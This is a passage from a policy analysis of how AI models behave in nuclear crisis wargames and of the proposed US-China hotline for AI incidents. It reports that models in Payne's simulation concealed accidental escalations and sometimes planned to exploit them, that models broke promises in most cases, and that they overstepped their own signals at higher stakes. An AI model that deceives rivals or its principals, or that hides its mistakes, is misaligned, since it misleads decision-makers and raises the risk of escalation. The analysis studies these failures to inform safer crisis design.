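| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Games in which the model reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting position.

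The averages hide how much the reliability of Claude's signals varied with the level of escalation. At low levels, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. A rival that had learned to trust Claude over small matters would have been badly misled when the stakes rose. Kydd's theory of reassurance predicts this danger, since a hostile state can be honest when it has little to lose by it. For the same reason, years of accurate notices about routine missile tests are only weak evidence that a government will tell the truth in a crisis.

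Rivals usually did not back down right after a threat. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y", and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. But models could make threats in every game, so we don't know how often rivals would have de-escalated without them.

The accidents in Payne's simulation come closest to an AI incident. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. This happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompt invited the model to consider telling its rival, but no model said the act was unintended. Some planned to exploit the accident, for example by letting the rival think them reckless. The rivals treated the accidents as evidence of bad character. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated the lesser action it had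 chosen.

These results suggest that a government should not expect an AI adviser to recommend admitting a mistake just because that option is available. The adviser would need instructions to consider what the rival will believe if nobody explains the mistake. The results do not mean that officials would also stay silent.

Deadlines also changed the models' behaviour. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three quarters of its games. Testers who had seen only the games without a deadline would have considered it safe. Payne used different scenarios in the two sets of games, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

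The scenarios also encouraged aggression. One model was always the aggressor, some prompts warned that the opportunity might not come again, and territory decided who won. The nuclear rates should not be read as forecasts for real governments. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use wargames run with language models to inform planning or crisis response without an auditable case that doing so is safe. He worries, among other things, that when a model also acts as referee, its wording determines what happens in the simulated world and can itself cause escalation. He would use such games mainly to look for faults in AI advisers. League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, also call for researchers to calibrate AI players and run carefully controlled games.

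The newest benchmark asks leading models for their opinions on nuclear policy instead of putting them in a simulated crisis. The AI company Scale AI and CSIS released it on 3 December 2026 (Scale AI, *Introducing NDM Bench*, 2026). This kind of test can show which models lean towards escalation, but not whether two sides that exchange messages are less likely to fight.

### Games with and without messages

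*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Two copies of the same model play a game in which each chooses, in every period, whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends when either attacks or after ten periods, a limit the models do not know about. In one version, they can post non-binding public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games of each version.

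| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 80 | 80 |
| Games that ended in war | 52 | 34 |
| Both sides attacked | 27 | 7 |
| Only one side attacked | 25 | 27 |
| Wars that began in the first period | 51 | 33 |

Allowing messages cut the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%. The whole decline came from games in which both sides attacked, while one-sided attacks did not become rarer. Messages therefore seem to have reduced mutual fear but not exploitation. This is similar to Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which talk prevents most arms races but leaves peaceful states exposed to a few liars.

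However, as Chupilkin describes the game, each side could read the other's messages only in later periods, and nearly all the wars began in the first. A rival's messages therefore cannot explain why some models held back in the first period. Perhaps the option to communicate led them to predict cooperation, or writing a friendly message made them more likely to act on it. Either effect would be a benefit of having a channel, but neither would be evidence that a message changed its recipient's decision.

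The effect also varied between models. Sonnet never went to war in either of the first two versions, while messages cut GPT-5 Mini's war rate by 45 percentage points. In a third version, without messages, the models knew the game would last exactly ten periods, and all 80 games ended in war. This result and Payne's results suggest that fixed deadlines are dangerous when AI models advise on a crisis.

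The payoffs also differ from those of a true security-seeker. Chupilkin told the models that the best outcome was to attack a rival that did nothing, whereas the best outcome in a stag hunt is mutual restraint. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models on four games, including a stag hunt. Each pair of models played ten rounds, and in half of the 19,200 pairings each player sent a one-sentence message before choosing. This time both players saw the messages before they acted.

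Across all four games, players switched between their two options 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. With messages, they also cooperated more and scored higher. But without messages, two of the models had alternated almost mechanically, even in a game where one option was always better. The messages may have done more to help a confused model choose consistently than to build trust. In the stag hunt, messages barely changed how often Falcon, one of the other models, switched.

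*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models keep their promises. Nine leading models played six well-known games, such as one in which players share a fishery that collapses if they catch too much. Each model was told what it and the other players had announced, then chose its move privately. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases, usually with no sign in their written reasoning that they knew they were doing so. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, and a person might also feel less bound by a promise that someone else had written.

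None of these experiments compared promises a rival could verify with ones it couldn't, or had one side leave a hotline call unanswered. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes that little research has examined how models use communication over long periods to advance their own goals. The human wargames varied aircraft and technology but not whether the two sides could talk. Researchers have therefore barely tested whether exchanging signals prevents miscalculation between people in a crisis involving AI.

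### An experiment that would test the question

A suitable experiment could begin with an autonomous boat firing on a rival country's ship. In half of the games, the boat's owner ordered the attack, and in the other half the boat malfunctioned. Only the owner knows which happened. Experimenters also randomly assign the two sides no communication channel, an ordinary channel, or a channel through which the owner can send evidence that is hard to fake, such as a command log whose digital fingerprint the rival already holds. Players may lie, stay silent or refuse to answer.

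An experiment would need to measure retaliation separately after accidents and after deliberate attacks, because the number of wars alone would not show whether a channel helps players tell them apart. Suppose that without a channel the injured side retaliates 60% of the time in both cases. A channel that carries useful information would reduce retaliation after accidents and leave it at about 60% after deliberate attacks. If an ordinary channel instead cut retaliation to 40% in both cases, it would have made players more forgiving but no better at recognizing accidents, and an aggressor would learn to blame malfunctions.

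Such an experiment would need about 600 games. Three kinds of channel and two kinds of incident make six combinations, and each would need nearly 100 games to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% at the usual standard of significance. With one player on each side, 600 games would require 1,200 people, twice as many as in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, and with teams of five they would require 6,000. AI models could play the games cheaply and help researchers find badly written scenarios, but their results could not replace those of human players.

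Ideally, Chinese officers would play the Chinese side. If that were impossible, researchers in both countries could run the same games separately and compare how often their own officers believed an admission.

### When software reads a rival's messages

Officials may rely on an AI model to summarise what a rival has said, even if they never let it choose an action. Payne's games give some idea of the mistakes a model might make in that role. Before each move, the models used a record of their rival's past behaviour to predict what it would do.

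| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in points on the escalation scale | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average tendency | almost none | 43 points too low | 55 points too high |
| Predictions at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

An error of 200 points is almost as large as the gap between general nuclear signalling and an explicit nuclear threat. The models also erred in different directions, so an official who relied on GPT-5.2 would tend to see a rival as calmer than an official who relied on Gemini would.

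The models had particular trouble predicting rivals that changed their behaviour. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, and twice it launched a devastating nuclear strike just after Gemini had predicted that it would hold back. In one of these games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a real attack. A summary that mentioned this risk mid-paragraph and then forecast restraint could easily mislead a busy official.

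Language may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models faced a decision about using nuclear weapons after an identical history of moves, with only the language of the prompt changed. The title implies that a model is less likely to recommend a strike when asked in Japanese. If changing the language can change a model's recommendation, a government should not assume that its software will treat a Chinese message and its English translation alike.

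These studies measure predictions and choices. None of them tested whether a model's summary of a diplomatic message preserved the tone, the conditions attached to a threat or a deliberate ambiguity. Small details can matter a great deal, as Nixon's one-word misquotation of Brezhnev in 1973 shows. If software had a 5% chance of distorting each message, an exchange of 20 messages would have a 64% chance of at least one distortion.

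Researchers could test how well AI summaries convey the intent of diplomatic messages by asking diplomats to write new messages and privately record what they meant. Some officials would read the full messages and others only the summaries, and researchers could compare how well each group understood the writers' intentions. Messages from famous past crises would be a poor test because the models have probably learned how those crises ended.

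Officials could make a dangerous mistake in a crisis by accepting an AI summary that left out a threat, or by ignoring an accurate warning because it came from software. Samotin (2026), who ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, distinguishes automation bias (relying too much on a machine's recommendations) from algorithm aversion (distrusting them too soon). She writes that there is still little evidence of how armed forces actually interact with AI.

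A rival that knew or guessed which commercial model its opponent used could also try out different wordings on that model until the summary sounded reassuring. Staff can reduce these risks by putting the original text and a human translation next to every summary, and by quoting threats, deadlines and conditions in full. Translators produced first versions within minutes in 1967, so this need not cause much delay.

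## The US-China channel for AI incidents

### What the two governments agreed

The United States and China have published only a few sentences about the channel they agreed to set up in September 2026. Their officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, after President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to such talks. Ruhl warned soon afterwards that the diplomats would need to find practical measures quickly. The governments had to start again in May 2026, when they agreed at a summit in Beijing to hold a new round of talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

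The proposal for a channel came out of trade negotiations. On the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

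Xi was in Washington for the summit from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet that included the channel, and China published its own list of results. The main texts are the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Lonergan quotes, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

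| | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese list never uses the phrase. Most people take superintelligence to mean AI far more capable than any human, which would exclude the steering software of a drone boat. The Trump administration seems to mean AI in general. If so, the difference in wording is harmless, but an officer who loses control of a drone boat should not have to guess whether the term covers it.

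Chinese officials also describe the channel's purpose differently. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI", a phrase that does not cover malfunctions. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, so Chinese officials might want to use the channel to complain about AI-made political videos that Washington regards as free speech.

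The Chinese list mentions separately, after its eight numbered items, that the two armed forces are to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) carries a similar account from the Associated Press. On 10 October a reporter asked China's defence ministry what the two militaries planned to do next. The spokesman, Chen Xi, promised better communication but gave no date for the memorandum and did not mention AI, according to China Military Online's bilingual report (2026).

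### What happened in November

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, and *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. The channel would let them alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

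Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

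It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. There is also no public sign that the channel has opened. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives officials an obvious deadline for settling the details.

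### What should count as an incident

Bessent has described warnings about serious incidents that involve a country's own models, while Wang spoke of misuse and abuse. Earlier sections examined a different danger, which is behaviour that a rival could take for a deliberate act. The two governments would report different events over the channel depending on which of these three it is meant to cover.

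| Event | Serious incident with a country's own model | Misuse or abuse | Act a rival could mistake for an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's AI agent breaks into another American company's network | Yes | No | No |
| Criminals use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| A navy's drone boat loses contact and rams a foreign ship | Perhaps not, if "model" means a large commercial system | No | Yes |
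| Software wrongly reports that a Chinese ship is carrying nuclear parts | Yes | No | Only if forces start to act on it |

The hospital case may be the most common. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, that people were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks. If anyone can download a model, the attackers may have no connection with China, and Beijing may know less about the attack than the hospital does. Beijing could hardly be responsible for reporting every crime committed with a Chinese model, but it could say, if asked, whether its own forces were involved.

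A workable definition of an AI incident might have three parts: an AI system has affected, or is about to affect, the other country's forces, territory or networks; its owner did not intend the effect, or does not yet know why it happened; and the other country could reasonably take it for a hostile act.

The second part needs the words "does not yet know". Engineers may take days to find a fault, so if governments had to report only confirmed malfunctions, the warning would arrive long after the other side had decided how to respond. The first part would exclude the false report about the Chinese ship until American forces moved to intercept the ship. That seems right for an urgent alert, though the two countries could discuss such near misses later in the dialogue.

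The third part depends on judgement, and a government may judge in its own favour, as it could under the 1971 US-Soviet agreement. The two countries could limit this by listing events that always count, such as a collision involving an uncrewed military vehicle, or an armed drone that loses contact with its operators near the other side's ships.

A low threshold for sending alerts would produce more of them, but staff might stop taking them seriously. If officers sent ten alerts a week and one in 500 concerned a real danger of escalation, the desk would handle about 520 alerts a year, about one of which would involve that danger. With a high threshold, the desk might receive only that alert, and the staff on duty might never have answered one before. Labelling alerts as urgent or routine would help, because staff could practise on the routine ones without treating each as a crisis.

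Governments also have a reason to report too little, since a report can reveal a flaw. In Chow's South China Morning Post article, former American officials said that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read those remarks and so have reason to share less. The first alert should therefore only have to state which system or network is affected, when the trouble began, and whether the owner has stopped it.

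### Ruhl's agreement and Jiang's hotline

In 2024, Ruhl proposed a hotline for AI incidents, two years before the US and Chinese governments agreed to set one up. It would cover both civilian and military systems, and it could be a new line or an agreement to discuss AI on the existing ones. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and US officers want to tell the Chinese military that the drone's behaviour is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system built by a company in a third country is accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments might then have only minutes to act together.

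The second scenario differs from those the older hotlines were built for because neither government owns the system. Officials would have less to lose by calling, since they would not have to answer an accusation or admit responsibility. They would still need to know which company to contact and what to ask it to switch off.

Ruhl also proposes an agreement modelled on the 1971 one, under which each country would give notice of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. The notices about military systems would serve roughly the same purpose as launch notices. If Chinese captains know that a new class of American drone boat steers itself, they have an explanation other than hostile intent when one behaves oddly.

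Notices of training runs would serve a different purpose from notices of missile tests. A missile test shows up on radar and can look like an attack, but training a model sets off no alarm. Notices of training runs might make rivals less anxious about secret breakthroughs, or more anxious if the runs turned out to be larger than expected. Rivals could not easily check the notices, which would also depend on companies telling their own governments about the runs first. Ruhl pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required American companies to do so, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

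Tianjiao Jiang has proposed a dedicated hotline between the US and Chinese militaries. In the first hour after an AI incident, an honest officer could usually say only that it was still under investigation. Though that may sound evasive, it is better than an early denial that later proves false, which would give the other side good reason to distrust everything else said on the line.

Jiang's hotline would reach people who can stop a weapon, but they may know nothing about a company's model that has escaped its tests. Ruhl's would cover both cases but would involve more owners, more agencies and a longer list of events. The channel the governments have announced appears about as broad as Ruhl's, but neither country has published a commitment to give the advance notices he proposed.

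### Economic officials or the armed forces

Economic officials have led the work so far. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department, without naming it, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The commerce ministry's statements in September suggest that it is at least partly responsible.

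Running the channel through economic officials has some advantages. The New York meeting was the eighth round of economic talks, so the officials know each other. They also have a reason to keep meeting, since they were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. Beijing has repeatedly broken off military contacts, usually over Taiwan, but it would lose more by breaking off trade talks. Economic ministries also deal with companies, which develop most of the leading AI models.

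But an economic dispute could disrupt an economic channel. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. If Beijing suspended the economic talks in protest, it might also stop answering AI alerts.

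Economic officials also have no authority over the forces involved. The Chinese military answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, and the commerce ministry cannot order it to recall a drone or say where the drone is. Officials in both capitals would have to relay each question between economic and military organisations. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so one capital is usually outside office hours, whereas military command centres have officers on duty all night.

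It may be best to divide the work. Economic officials could run the dialogue, compare testing methods and handle incidents at companies, while a military desk handled anything that involved the other side's forces. The planned memorandum on crisis communication would be a natural place to set up the desk. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts suggests an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

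A second hotline between the US and China makes communication more reliable only if it can stay open when the first fails, but Chinese leaders might close both for the same reason.

The two governments still have to set deadlines for replies, and these should differ by type of reply. The person who receives an alert could acknowledge it within five minutes and say within 30 minutes whether the system is still running, while the explanation might reasonably take a week. Neither government has also said what an alert would oblige anyone to do. The system's owner could promise to pause it and keep its records, and the other side could promise not to take advantage of the pause. Without any such promise, an alert might cause alarm and leave the recipient to decide alone what to do.

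### A hypothetical hour

The following example and its times are invented. An American military supply network has an autonomous cyber defence tool that can disable the computers an attack comes from. Commanders gave it this power because people react too slowly. The roles of the US and China could just as easily be reversed.

| Minute | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hackers from a third country attack the supply network | The hackers are working through a military server that they have secretly taken over |
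| 1 | The tool disables the server and records a successful defence | The server also carries status reports from a missile base, and these stop |
| 4 | The hackers continue through a second server, and the tool disables that as well | The backup route for the reports fails |
| 10 | Operators see two blocked attacks and nothing unusual | Analysts trace both failures to American military computers |
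| 25 | Nobody has looked further | Commanders order missile launchers to leave the base, where a first strike could destroy them |
| 45 | An engineer realises that the servers belonged to the Chinese military and switches off the tool | Technicians are still trying to restore the reports |
| 60 | Analysts report that Chinese missile launchers are on the move | The launchers are still dispersing |

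Neither government has decided to attack the other. But Chinese officers have evidence of an American attack on nuclear command and control, and American officers will soon have evidence that China is preparing its nuclear forces. The United States could then put its own forces on alert, and China could respond with a second alert.

Bessent's remarks describe a channel in which each side alerts the other to incidents involving its own models. If the channel carried only these warnings, it would do nothing for the first 45 minutes, because the Americans do not yet know they have anything to report. The Chinese notice the problem first, so they need the right to ask a question and get a quick answer.

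Suppose a Chinese duty officer uses a line between the two militaries to send a question at minute 10. If the message takes two minutes and the American desk needs eight more to find the tool and stop it, the tool is off at minute 20, five minutes before the order to move the launchers. Suppose instead that the question goes through economic officials. The Chinese military takes ten minutes to reach and brief the commerce ministry, the message takes five, the US Treasury takes ten to find the right office in the Pentagon, and that office takes ten to stop the tool. The tool is off at minute 45, when the engineer would have stopped it anyway.

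Both timings assume that the Chinese officer is allowed to send the question without waiting for approval from the country's leaders. The record of unanswered calls gives little reason to expect this unless Beijing grants the authority beforehand.

The officer also has reason not to reveal that the servers carry traffic from a missile base, since that would tell the Americans which servers to attack in a war. But without that detail, his question may look like one more complaint about hacking. The two countries could agree on a code for asking the other side to stop the activity first and discuss it afterwards. China might abuse the code to protect its own hackers, but the United States would lose little, since the tool could still block hostile traffic at the edge of its own network.

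The question would help even if China moved the launchers before getting an answer. American analysts who knew their own tool had cut off a Chinese base would have an innocent explanation for what they saw at minute 60. Without the question, the engineer's discovery might not reach them for hours, because engineers who maintain a supply network do not normally talk to analysts who watch missile bases.

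### Why "unauthorised" may not be believed

Suppose that at minute 46 an American officer tells China that the disruption was unauthorised. Before the message, Chinese officers might have thought there was a 30% chance that Washington had meant to cut the link. If an American government would send this message after 95% of accidents and 90% of deliberate attacks, receiving it lowers their estimate only to 29%.

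The word is also inaccurate, because commanders did authorise the tool to disable attacking computers. They did not foresee that it would disable these. A Chinese officer who later learned this could conclude that the Americans had lied. A truer message would be "Our automated defence did this, and no person chose the target", but that would reveal that American software can reach into Chinese military servers. Lawyers and intelligence officials might want to discuss it for much longer than an hour.

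The Americans' next actions would be better evidence. Suppose they say they have stopped the tool, and Chinese technicians can see that the interference has ended. If that would happen after 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, the chance that Washington interfered deliberately falls from 30% to about 5%. But if the purpose was to find out how China reacts, an American unit would be willing to stop once it had learned what it wanted. If half of deliberate attackers would do so, the chance falls only to about 19%.

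The same evidence would also reassure Chinese officers less during a confrontation over Taiwan, when they might start out 80% sure that the attack was deliberate. Even with the more favourable figures, they would put the chance at about 31% after the interference stopped, which may be far too high for commanders to bring the launchers back.

### Where the channel is too slow

By minute 4 the tool had cut both routes to the missile base, and no one in either country understood what had happened. Even an officer with full authority to reply could not have prevented the second failure.

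Only limits on the tool could have done that. Its commanders could have required a person to approve any action outside their own network, though the hackers might have done more damage while the tool waited. They could also have let it disable one outside computer, then stop until someone had checked the result. Under the second rule, the hackers could have attacked again through the second server, and the tool would have had to block their traffic at its own end. But Chinese commanders would have kept the backup route and continued to receive reports from the base, so they would have had less reason to move the launchers before somebody answered their question.
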